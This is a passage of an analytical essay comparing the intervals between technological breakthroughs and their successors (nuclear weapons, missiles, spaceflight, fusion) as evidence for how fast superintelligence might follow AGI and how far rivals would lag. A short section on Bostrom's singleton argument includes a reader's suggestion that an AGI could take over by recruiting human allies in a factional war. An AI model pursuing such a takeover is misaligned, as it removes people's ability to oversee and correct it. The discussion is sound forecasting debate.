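The hydrogen bomb intervals come only from countries that went on to build one. Pakistan tested atomic bombs in 1998 but has never tested a hydrogen bomb, so the comparison leaves it out. A fairer comparison includes other technologies, among them some whose expected successors never arrived.

### Getting the bomb to its target

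In 1945 the atomic bomb's usefulness depended on the aircraft that carried it. Three later inventions changed that. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies more than 5,500 kilometres and could destroy a city within half an hour of launch. A submarine-launched missile could do similar damage while hidden at sea. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that share one missile but can each be aimed at a different target.

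| Country | First atomic test | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1958 (13) | 1960 (15) | 1970 (25) |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1957 (8) | 1955 (6) | 1975 (26) |
| Britain | 1952 | none | 1968 (16) | 1994 (42) |
| France | 1960 | none | 1971 (11) | 1985 (25) |
| China | 1964 | 1980 (16) | 1982 (18) | 2015 (51) |

The figures in brackets are years since the country's first atomic test. The missile dates are first successful launches, or entry into service for Britain and France. The MIRV dates are entry into service, except China's, which is the year the US government reported its MIRVs. Britain bought its submarine missiles from the United States. The early Soviet launch, in 1955, was of a short-range missile from a surfaced submarine. The Soviet Union first launched one from underwater in 1960, 11 years after its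 first atomic test.

The United States could have had an intercontinental missile sooner. In 1946 the Air Force hired the Convair company to design one, but the project lost most of its government funding after a year, according to the National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs*. When the postwar budget cuts came, the Air Force preferred missiles that flew like pilotless aircraft, according to Air Force Magazine (2005). Convair spent what remained of its contract on three test flights, in which the rocket flew briefly and then crashed. The Air Force did not return to the idea until 1951.

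The United States already had a way to deliver bombs. *More Bang for the Buck* (Marolda, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1994) counts 35 specially modified bombers in the spring of 1948, 264 in the summer of 1950 and about 1,200 after 1955. A 1948 study of an attack with 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities projected 2.7 million deaths. By 1955 the United States had 2,280 bombs, and planners expected to destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities. Building more bombs and bombers therefore let the country threaten the Soviet Union with ruin three years before it had an intercontinental missile.

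Habit, as well as need, may have affected how quickly successors arrived. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) notes that a country's ability to adopt a new weapon depends partly on how much it would disrupt existing practice and the standing of the people in charge. The British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for the battleships, while the American and Japanese navies saw that it could change the nature of sea power. An air force run by bomber pilots had similar reasons to be unenthusiastic about missiles, which needed no pilots.

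The missile also lacked a suitable warhead. Early atomic bombs were heavy, and a missile that missed by several miles would have wasted one. In 1953 the Air Force was still planning for an operational missile in 1965. Early in 1954 a committee under John von Neumann advised that light hydrogen warheads, a successor to the atomic bomb, would make a much less accurate missile good enough, because the explosion would still destroy a city. The Air Force then gave its missile, the Atlas, high priority and flew it over its full range in 1958.

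The Soviet Union had more reason to hurry, since it had no bomber bases near the United States. Its R-7 missile made the first intercontinental flight on 21 August 1957. According to the website New Space Economy, the missile flew over 6,000 kilometres, but its dummy warhead broke up on re-entering the atmosphere, so the flight did not show that the missile could deliver a warhead. Four years later the Soviet Union still had four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones, according to an intelligence estimate that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites. *Nuclear U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (Kristensen and Norris, 2009) describes the early missiles on both sides as large and inaccurate, and as highly vulnerable because crews kept them above ground.

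The American submarine missile also needed a lighter warhead, but the wait was short. The navy first planned to fit four large liquid-fuelled missiles into each submarine. At a conference in 1956, Edward Teller said that the weapons laboratories could make a one-megaton warhead small enough for a much smaller, solid-fuelled missile. That December, before the warhead existed, the navy dropped its original plan in favour of the smaller missile, Polaris. A submerged submarine launched one 43 months later, in July 1960.

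### Why multiple warheads took longer

MIRVs needed parts that nobody had in 1958. After the main engines burn out, a small platform with its own thrusters sets a course, releases one warhead, then changes course and releases the next. That requires light warheads, precise guidance and a powerful computer that fits inside the missile. The United States took an intermediate step in 1964 with a Polaris missile whose three warheads all fell around a single target. By 1970 it had the Poseidon missile, with ten separately aimed warheads of 50 kilotons each, according to Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin's chapter in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016). The United States also wanted MIRVs because the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, which a large number of warheads would overwhelm.

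The Soviet government approved a MIRV missile in 1969 and deployed it in 1975. Its designers had not yet made warheads as small as the American ones, so they enlarged their heaviest missile from 184 tons to 211, which raised its payload from 5.8 tons to 8.8. Submarines had no room for larger missiles, and the Soviet navy did not deploy MIRVs until 1977.

In 1981 China released three satellites from one rocket, demonstrating the basic method for putting multiple warheads on a missile, but the first reports of Chinese missiles with multiple warheads came 34 years later. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the chapter on China for Krepon and colleagues, attributes part of the delay to technical problems. China had developed few warhead designs, most of them large, and it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, which made smaller ones hard to develop.

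Poor accuracy also held back China's move to multiple warheads. A warhead that lands twice as close to a hardened target needs only about an eighth of the yield to destroy it. Lewis thinks China replaced a single five-megaton warhead with three or four of about half a megaton each. That tenfold cut in yield requires slightly more than twice the accuracy. Chinese missiles had probably become at least about five times more accurate, with the typical miss falling from one or two nautical miles to 300 or 400 metres.

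But Lewis also finds that China could have taken many of these steps several years earlier. Its leaders wanted whatever the other powers had, but were in no rush because their strategy required only that some missiles survive an attack and reach their targets.

The United States, the Soviet Union and France each took 25 or 26 years to get from a first atomic test to MIRVs, but Britain took 42 years and China took 51.

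### From the first satellite to the first person in orbit

Rockets built for warheads also carried the first satellites and people into orbit. A modified R-7 launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957, and another version carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961, 42 months later. The United States took 49 months, from its first satellite in January 1958 to John Glenn's flight on an Atlas in February 1962. China launched its first satellite in April 1970 and its first astronaut in October 2003, more than 33 years later.

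The two early programmes had most of what they needed when they started. Soviet engineers had sized the R-7 to carry a very heavy hydrogen bomb, so it could lift a crewed capsule after fairly modest changes. Weapons designers were already working on how to bring warheads back through the atmosphere intact, which Gagarin's capsule also had to do. Both governments were willing to spend very large sums to be first.

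In 1970 China lacked the money and a large enough rocket for a crewed flight. It chose its first astronauts in the early 1970s but soon gave up the project. The government approved a new one in September 1992, and the first crewed flight followed 11 years later. Two-thirds of the time between 1970 and that flight had passed before the approval, roughly the same share as in the French hydrogen bomb programme.

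China took 33 years to go from its first satellite to its first crewed flight, but most countries that have launched satellites have never launched people. At least ten have put a satellite into orbit with their own rockets, and only three have sent people. France launched its first satellite in 1965 and later led a European project to build a crewed spaceplane, Hermes, which the partners abandoned in 1992. By then, French astronauts had already reached orbit on Soviet and American rockets. A country that can buy seats on another country's spacecraft has less reason to build its own, and satellites do most of the useful work in space without a crew.

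Whether successors usually arrive therefore depends on whether we count the first arrival anywhere or check each country or company that achieved the earlier breakthrough. A person reached orbit within four years of the first satellite, but most countries with satellites have never put anyone into orbit themselves. For AI, the first arrival anywhere matters more if a single superintelligence would change the world, while the record of individual countries and companies matters more for predicting what a particular company will do.

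### Fusion power

In a few cases, called *unfinished cases*, no one has yet achieved the expected successor, so only a minimum interval is known. The best-known example is the fusion power station. In 1955, less than three years after the first hydrogen bomb, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades.

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, which a power station cannot do. Engineers have to heat the fuel another way, hold it together long enough to react, and do this continuously or repeatedly at a price customers will pay. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a small target containing fusion fuel and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy back. That was the first controlled fusion reaction to release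 more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was only about a hundredth of the electricity used.

It is still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own SPARC machine to be next. Money is no longer scarce. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports almost $10 billion in private investment over the past decade and at least three companies promising commercial plants by the early 2030s. One of them, Helion Energy, says it will supply Microsoft by 2028, a date that TechSpot openly disbelieves in *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Pacific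 Fusion began building a $1 billion test facility in New Mexico in August 2026 and hopes for net energy by 2030, according to Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026).

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has also published the design of its first power plant, and says its papers confirm that the plant will produce more electricity than it uses. Some of the researchers Gibney cites want to see results from a working reactor first, and say that large engineering problems remain. Given the record, that seems the safer view. If the companies keep to their schedules, the first fusion power station will arrive about 80 years after the hydrogen bomb.

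### A base on the Moon

No one has built a Moon base, but for different reasons. Six American crews landed between July 1969 and December 1972, and the later ones stayed about three days. Two months after the first landing, advisers to President Nixon proposed a programme that included a lunar base by the 1980s and a flight to Mars. Nixon approved little of it apart from the space shuttle.

A Moon base was physically possible, but the United States had gone to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and once it had won, few politicians wanted to keep paying. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. A base would have required regular flights on one of the most expensive rockets ever built, to do research that had no customer.

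Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. The United States and China both plan new landings and eventually a base, and China aims to land people by 2030. Rivalry has again given governments a reason to spend, but more than 57 years after the first landing in 1969, there is still no base.

### How missing cases distort the average

A small worked example shows what happens when someone leaves out the unfinished cases.

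| Breakthrough and successor | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite to Soviet person in orbit | October 1957 | April 1961 | 3.5 |
| American atomic bomb to hydrogen bomb | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| American person in orbit to Moon landing | February 1962 | July 1969 | 7.4 |
| Chinese satellite to Chinese person in orbit | April 1970 | October 2003 | 33.5 |
| Moon landing to Moon base | July 1969 | not yet | more than 57 |
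| Hydrogen bomb to fusion power station | November 1952 | not yet | about 74 so far |

The four finished intervals have a median of about 7 years. Including the two unfinished cases, the Moon base and the fusion power station, raises the median to about 20 years, halfway between the two middle values of 7.4 and 33.5. Both unfinished intervals are already longer than every finished one, so the median will stay the same whenever they end, or if they never do.

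An ordinary average, by contrast, depends on how long the unfinished cases take. The four finished cases average about 13 years. The average for all six is at least 30 years, and that minimum rises every year the last two remain unfinished.

I chose these six cases to illustrate the error, so they can't be used to estimate the true figure. Adding the American interval from satellite to astronaut, about four years, would bring the median back down to 7.4. Adding France instead, which has waited 61 years since its first satellite, would raise it to 33.5. Both additions would be reasonable, so a writer could get the answer they wanted by choosing which cases to include, even if every date were correct.

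Adding famous failures can also overcorrect, because people remember fusion power and the Moon base for their spectacular promises. A fair sample would start from a list of expected successors written before anyone knew which would arrive. The six cases do support the weaker conclusion that a forecast based only on successors that arrived will predict too short a wait. Half of the six took more than ten years. Six cases are too few to show that Lifland's one-in-five chance of a wait that long for superintelligence is too low, but they are a good reason not to set it at zero.

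### Why some successors come quickly

The blogger Jason Crawford suggests in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that a long wait for an invention needs a special explanation only if it had been technically possible and had a market for years. An invention will not happen without both. Technical possibility can depend on basic science, as antibiotics depended on the germ theory of disease.

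Such unexplained waits seem to be rare. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not, and that people tend to invent useful things quite quickly once they become possible. The aeroplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight. Some inventions that look overdue turn out to have needed something else first.

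This fits the missile record well, since Polaris followed within four years of the promise of a light warhead. The laser is another example. Physicists had built its predecessor, the maser, which does the same thing with microwaves, in 1954. According to Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988), the idea of using light dates from late 1957, and there were five working versions by the end of 1960. Finding the idea took longer than building the first device.

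Like a list of hydrogen bomb tests, however, Potter's study includes only inventions that exist, so it leaves out fusion power. It also measures only the delay after an invention becomes possible, while the wait for a successor includes the time before that. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic about that earlier period. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if one hard step takes decades to solve. The laser took far less time than his range and fusion took half a century more, so the range is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

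The completed projects took more similar lengths of time when counted from the point of serious commitment. Polaris took under four years from the navy's decision, and the Atlas about four and a half from its move to high priority. Soviet MIRVs took six years, the Moon landing eight from President Kennedy's speech in May 1961, and China's first astronaut eleven. But governments usually commit themselves after engineers tell them that a project is feasible, so the programmes most likely to fail never start. These cases therefore don't show that a determined programme will get its successor within about a decade. Governments did fund fusion, from the early 1950s onwards, and it failed to keep to any schedule.

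High cost and low demand stopped the Moon base, but they seem less likely to stop superintelligence. A company with AGI would expect to be able to sell a better system, and could use the AGI's earnings to fund its development. Regulation or a very expensive first version could still weaken the incentive to build it. A missing component is much harder to rule out, because people often learn what was missing only after they find it. Bhabha's audience in 1955 did not know about many of the instabilities in hot fuel that would delay fusion for decades.

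Potter's result also bears on what an automated research workforce could find. Marginal Revolution cites randomised clinical trials as an idea that could have come much earlier, since they required little equipment. A hundred million tireless researchers would be good at finding such ideas. If many such ideas remain in AI, progress could be very fast without new hardware. But if AI resembles the inventions in Potter's study, most of the easy ideas have already been found, and many of the rest depend on things like more computing power or the results of a long experiment.

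## Do rivals repeat the first step before the leader takes the second?

The United States became the first country to test a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. By then, the Soviet Union had possessed the atomic bomb for 38 months, and Britain had tested one a few weeks earlier.

The order depends on whether the rival lag or the successor interval is shorter. The Soviet rival lag for the atomic bomb was 49 months and the American successor interval was 87, so the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb before the United States had a hydrogen bomb. If the Americans had needed only two years, they would have had hydrogen bombs before any other country had a nuclear weapon. Many people fear that one AI developer could similarly have superintelligence before anyone else has AGI.

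Three other races between the same two countries followed the nuclear pattern.

| Earlier and later capability | First anywhere | Rival's own version | Later capability, first anywhere | Time from rival's version to later capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | United States, November 1952 | 38 months |
| Satellite, person in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | Soviet Union, April 1961 | 38 months |
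| Person in orbit, Moon landing | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | United States, July 1969 | 89 months |
| Intercontinental missile, MIRVs | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, 1958 | United States, 1970 | about 12 years |

In each case, the rival matched the first capability years before anyone achieved the second. The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit and flew the first intercontinental missile, but the United States was first to land people on the Moon and first with MIRVs, so leading at the first step did not guarantee leading at the second. However, these were two very large countries that spent whatever they needed to keep up with each other, and most rivals are slower. People also did all the research. If AGI speeds up its owner's research and nobody else's, the leader could reach the next capability sooner while rivals take just as long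 to match the first.

### When a few months are enough

Nick Bostrom compares several races for strategic technologies in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary for an online reading group. Despite these fairly short leads, Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

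He reasons that the value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is progressing. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one a few months behind the other. They are nearly equal at any given moment if progress is slow, but if it is very fast, the follower can be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if the follower's own rapid rise has begun.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, a follower four months behind has a little under half as much as the leader. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to produce a 100,000-fold gain in a year. At that rate, a follower four months behind has about a fiftieth of the leader's effective compute, and one seven months behind has less than an eight-hundredth. Measured in orders of magnitude, a fiftyfold advantage is about a third of the gap in effective compute between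 GPT-2 and GPT-4, and nobody knows whether it would be decisive.

Bostrom also thinks the gap depends on how easily ideas spread, whether governments seize the winnings, and whether it gets easier to stay ahead once a project is far enough in front. He thinks even a rival watching the leader closely could need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers questioned this, arguing that a government with good enough spies could simply run the leader's code. Another reader answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers. The French hydrogen bomb programme supports the second reader, since it left Carayol's design almost unused for five months.

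### Christiano's reply about small groups

In a guest section of Grace's summary, Paul Christiano argues that new technologies seldom let a small group take over. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. It also has a strong reason to share, because a technology is worth more when more people use it, so most inventors sell or lease what they have. In a war they won't sell to the enemy, but they will share with allies, until only a handful of competing coalitions are left.

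Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, and even then its output would be about $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world's. The leading AI developers now have larger budgets than the one he had in mind. A company with $100 billion to spend would need a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. That is still an enormous gain, but the objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014.

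One reader replied that a project could win without outproducing the whole world, perhaps by overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere or by stealing wealth faster than other people create it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a government would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company would be to steal the world's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, so the two disagree mainly about how likely such gains are. Grace thought most people who doubt that a single project will dictate the future also disagree with Bostrom mainly on this point.

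Grace adds that all the copies of one AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because the developer may have sold them to thousands of customers with different aims. She expects that either selling or hoarding will be clearly better, depending on the circumstances. The inventor of writing, for example, would have gained little by keeping it secret.

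Her readers also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Several pointed out that the Spaniards got a lot of help from disease and from local peoples who wanted to be rid of their rulers. Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. That is a fair answer, but the Spaniards had a much bigger advantage in weapons than a few months of progress would give. The conquests are therefore evidence that a small group can win with a huge lead, but only weak evidence about short leads.

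### How long three military leads lasted

In 2014 the Pentagon began a programme of new technologies meant to restore its edge over China and Russia, at an estimated cost of at least $18 billion over the first five years. Mark Brow, an Air Force intelligence officer, wanted to know how long such an edge could be expected to last. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, compared three cases on four variables:

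- the political context, such as whether two great powers faced each other or several did;
- each country's scientific capacity, industry and resources;
- security, meaning how well the leader kept its secrets;
- systemic integration, meaning how well a country fitted the technology into its forces and its strategy.

| Technology | Lead | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | about nine months, in 1940 | Germany organised its own radars for air defence |
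| Atomic weapons | United States over the Soviet Union | under five years, to 1949 | the Soviet test |
| Stealth aircraft | United States over everyone | nearly twenty years, to 2002 | Chinese and Russian countermeasures |

Only the atomic lead measures how long a rival took to repeat the first step. Germany already had radar in 1940, and its sets were smaller, more accurate and easier to move than the British ones. Britain's advantage was the Dowding system, which combined radar reports with central control of the fighters, so that pilots took off only when there was something to intercept. The Germans picked up the British radar signals before the Battle of Britain, but the German air force's head of signals, General Wolfgang Martini, could not believe that the British would use such a long wavelength for radar. The nine-month figure may also be too high, since historians usually date the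 battle from July to October.

The stealth lead ended differently again, because rivals built defences against American forces before they had stealth fighters of their own. A stealth aircraft is hard to detect on radar, and the United States combined it with bombs that could hit precise targets. In the Gulf War of 1991, the F-117 flew 2% of the attack sorties and struck nearly 40% of the strategic targets. China and Russia responded with layered defences designed to keep American forces at a distance. Brow dates the end of the lead to 2002 because an American think tank published its first public papers on those defences that year, but the date is rather arbitrary. Rivals took longer to build stealth fighters. Russia first flew one in 2010 and China in 2011, about thirty years after the F-117.

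Brow ranks systemic integration first among the four variables and an unstable political context second. He ranks resources lower because a country without them can't compete at all. He also ranks security low, since secrecy delays a rival only a little once it has seen the technology work. He expects no lead to last long when two great powers watch each other as closely as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

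The ranking is hard to defend with so few cases. Integration explains the radar and stealth leads, but Brow himself finds it unimportant for atomic weapons. He also says that spies considerably shortened the Soviet project and that strict secrecy protected stealth until 1991, which suggests that security should rank higher. The Soviet project also conflicts with his conclusion that a country with far fewer resources will always lose the technological edge. On the index he uses, which averages a country's share of the world's population, energy, steel and military strength, the Soviet score in 1946 was about a third of the American score at the end of the war. The Soviet Union still caught up in four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had expected a monopoly of at least twenty.

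Groves underestimated how much Stalin was willing to spend. After Hiroshima, the scientific director of the Soviet project received orders to build a bomb quickly and "not count the cost". A public demonstration of AGI could have the same effect on a government that had left AGI development to its companies.

The radar case may be the most useful for AI. A developer that reaches AGI first but uses it mainly to answer customers' questions could lose to one that gets there slightly later and puts nearly all copies of its AGI to work on research. The stealth case shows that a rival may not need its own version of a technology to weaken the leader's position. Better computer security, for instance, would make one possible use of a superintelligence less effective, though it is much harder to prepare for a system whose abilities nobody has seen.

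### How far behind the AI followers are

The closest available measure of the rival lag in AI compares *open-weight models* with the best closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in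 at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open-weight model's own score had to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four months to fourteen, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025. The method differs slightly from the one used to measure the open-weight lag, since it treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. This may partly explain why the Chinese lag looks longer than the open-weight lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

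Later estimates of the lag for particular skills are mostly longer than four months. Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

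| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tests by AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
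| Open-weight and closed models, cyber index by Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

News reports from the autumn disagree about which way the gap is moving. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both figures could be right, because we can infer little about time from a percentage gap in test scores unless we also know how fast scores are rising. The eight-point gap that Epoch AI measured in the spring was only about 5% of the leading model's score, but it took four months to close.

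### Why the real lags are probably longer

Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The other reason is that companies do not always release their best models. If the leader uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and the follower releases its model as soon as it is ready, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Unreleased models matter most for this question, because a company with AGI could start using it for research long before any customer saw it.

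These figures also cover rivals further behind than the nearest ones. The best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between 5 February and 5 March 2026 all score between 155 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each score is uncertain by several points. So the public rival lag among the leading American companies was a matter of weeks. Their unreleased models could be further apart.

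A follower can be dangerous without matching the leader. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A rival with a slightly older AGI could presumably do a lot to defend itself or cause damage.

### If the present lags continue

Most forecasts of the time between the leader's first and second steps are longer than these lags. Aschenbrenner expects about a year from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, and Lifland's median forecast is two years from automated coding to superintelligence. In either case, a rival seven months behind would reach AGI before the leader reached superintelligence, as the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb before the United States had the hydrogen bomb. If superintelligence takes as long to follow AGI as Narayanan and Kapoor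 expect, many rivals will have AGI before the leader has superintelligence.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leader takes the second step before some rivals repeat the first. Only four months pass between an AI that can do the whole research job and superintelligence. A Chinese developer with the average lag would still be three months away from the research AI when the leader reached superintelligence, though another American company might not be. Whether the nuclear pattern repeats therefore depends on a difference of less than a year in the successor interval.

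The lag might also change. Followers now learn from models the leader sells, partly through *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. They couldn't learn this way from an AGI that the leader kept to itself. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation and American limits on exports of advanced chips among the pressures on Chinese developers. Theft would shorten the lag, as would researchers changing employers. A stolen model is more useful than a stolen bomb design because the thief can run it immediately on any suitable computers, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American atomic bomb.

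Even if rivals reach AGI in time, the leader may be the only one with superintelligence for a while. The United States was the only country with a staged hydrogen bomb for three years. The Soviet Union got through that period partly because its atomic bombs were still a threat, and partly because the United States at first had too few hydrogen bombs to use. Scarcity would protect rivals less in AI, since a developer can copy a finished model almost immediately. It is unclear whether an AGI could deter the owner of a superintelligence as an atomic bomb could deter the owner of a hydrogen bomb.

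### When a lead grows by itself

Bostrom and Christiano disagree about a sudden jump in capability. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND asks whether an ordinary head start could grow until rivals cannot recover. Sytsma uses the title term for a lead that reinforces itself through the economy, leaving the follower no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

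His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware that runs it. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful, and two equations are enough once the initial head start has faded:

- yearly change in the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap
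- yearly change in the use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

The number *a* is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research enough to outpace the spread of ideas, and negative if ideas spread faster. The number *b* measures how much a country learns from using its AI, and *c* measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. The number *d* is always negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too.

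The lead shrinks only if *a* + *d* is below zero and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. Suppose each gap would shrink by a fifth a year if left alone, so *a* and *d* are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year. Ideas spread equally fast in both examples, but in the second the leader learns more from use and turns what it learns into more use.

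This gives three ways for a lead to grow:

- **Self-improving AI.** If *a* is positive, the lead always grows. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.
- **Learning from use.** If *a* is negative, the lead can still grow when *b* and *c* are large enough, as in the example.
- **Reinvestment.** When hardware is scarce, neither country can use as much AI as it wants. The leader can then spend its higher income on more hardware, learn from the extra use, and earn more again.

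A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as much. Slow investment elsewhere in the economy delays the divergence between them but does not prevent it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead grew in about 79% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

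Those shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight draws were positive, and every positive draw guarantees a growing lead. He based the upper limit on an estimate that automated research could make software progress four times faster, assuming that half of that progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after ideas spread. He chose both fractions for simplicity, and lower ones would have produced fewer runaway leads.

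Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-improving AI. Reinvestment caused the gap in 80 of the others, and learning from use caused it in two. By that count, only about one in eighteen of the simulations without self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma is right that extreme dominance does not strictly require an intelligence explosion, but in his model it is rare without one.

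The length of the head start made only a modest difference. Sytsma tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, which cover the lags that Epoch AI and AISI have measured, and the share of simulations in which the lead grew hardly changed. When investment adjusted quickly, the share that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. If his model is roughly right, a rival three months behind is safer than one two years behind, but it can still fall far behind if AI improves itself.

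Change is also much slower in the model than in the fastest forecasts. With self-improving AI, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, which would give followers time to respond. Sytsma tested responses that began once the leader's income was five times theirs. A moderate programme to restrict the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of cases with it. A stronger programme prevented the gap in 93% and 12% of cases, respectively. Limiting how widely other countries used the leader's AI was much less effective.

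Those results assume that the follower can restrict the leader's hardware. At present, however, the United States leads in AI and already restricts its main follower's access to advanced chips, which is the policy that works best in the simulations. Sytsma also leaves out alliances, misuse and AI that escapes human control. Christiano's argument that small groups lose to larger ones applies less to his model, because the leader in it is a whole economy. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output needs a much smaller gain than a company does to outproduce everyone else.

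## How quickly have successors followed within AI so far?

AI's own breakthroughs and follow-ons are closer evidence than bombs and rockets. The successor interval is between 10 and 19 months in Go and mathematics, shorter than in any of the five hydrogen bomb programmes, but about 13 years for self-driving cars.

### AlphaGo and the programs that taught themselves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had learned from a large collection of human games and then from playing against itself. In October 2017, 19 months after the match, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it beat the 2016 version 100 games to none. By December a more general program, AlphaZero, had also taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi.

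DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature* rates four versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain per month since the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | about 120 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | about 110 |
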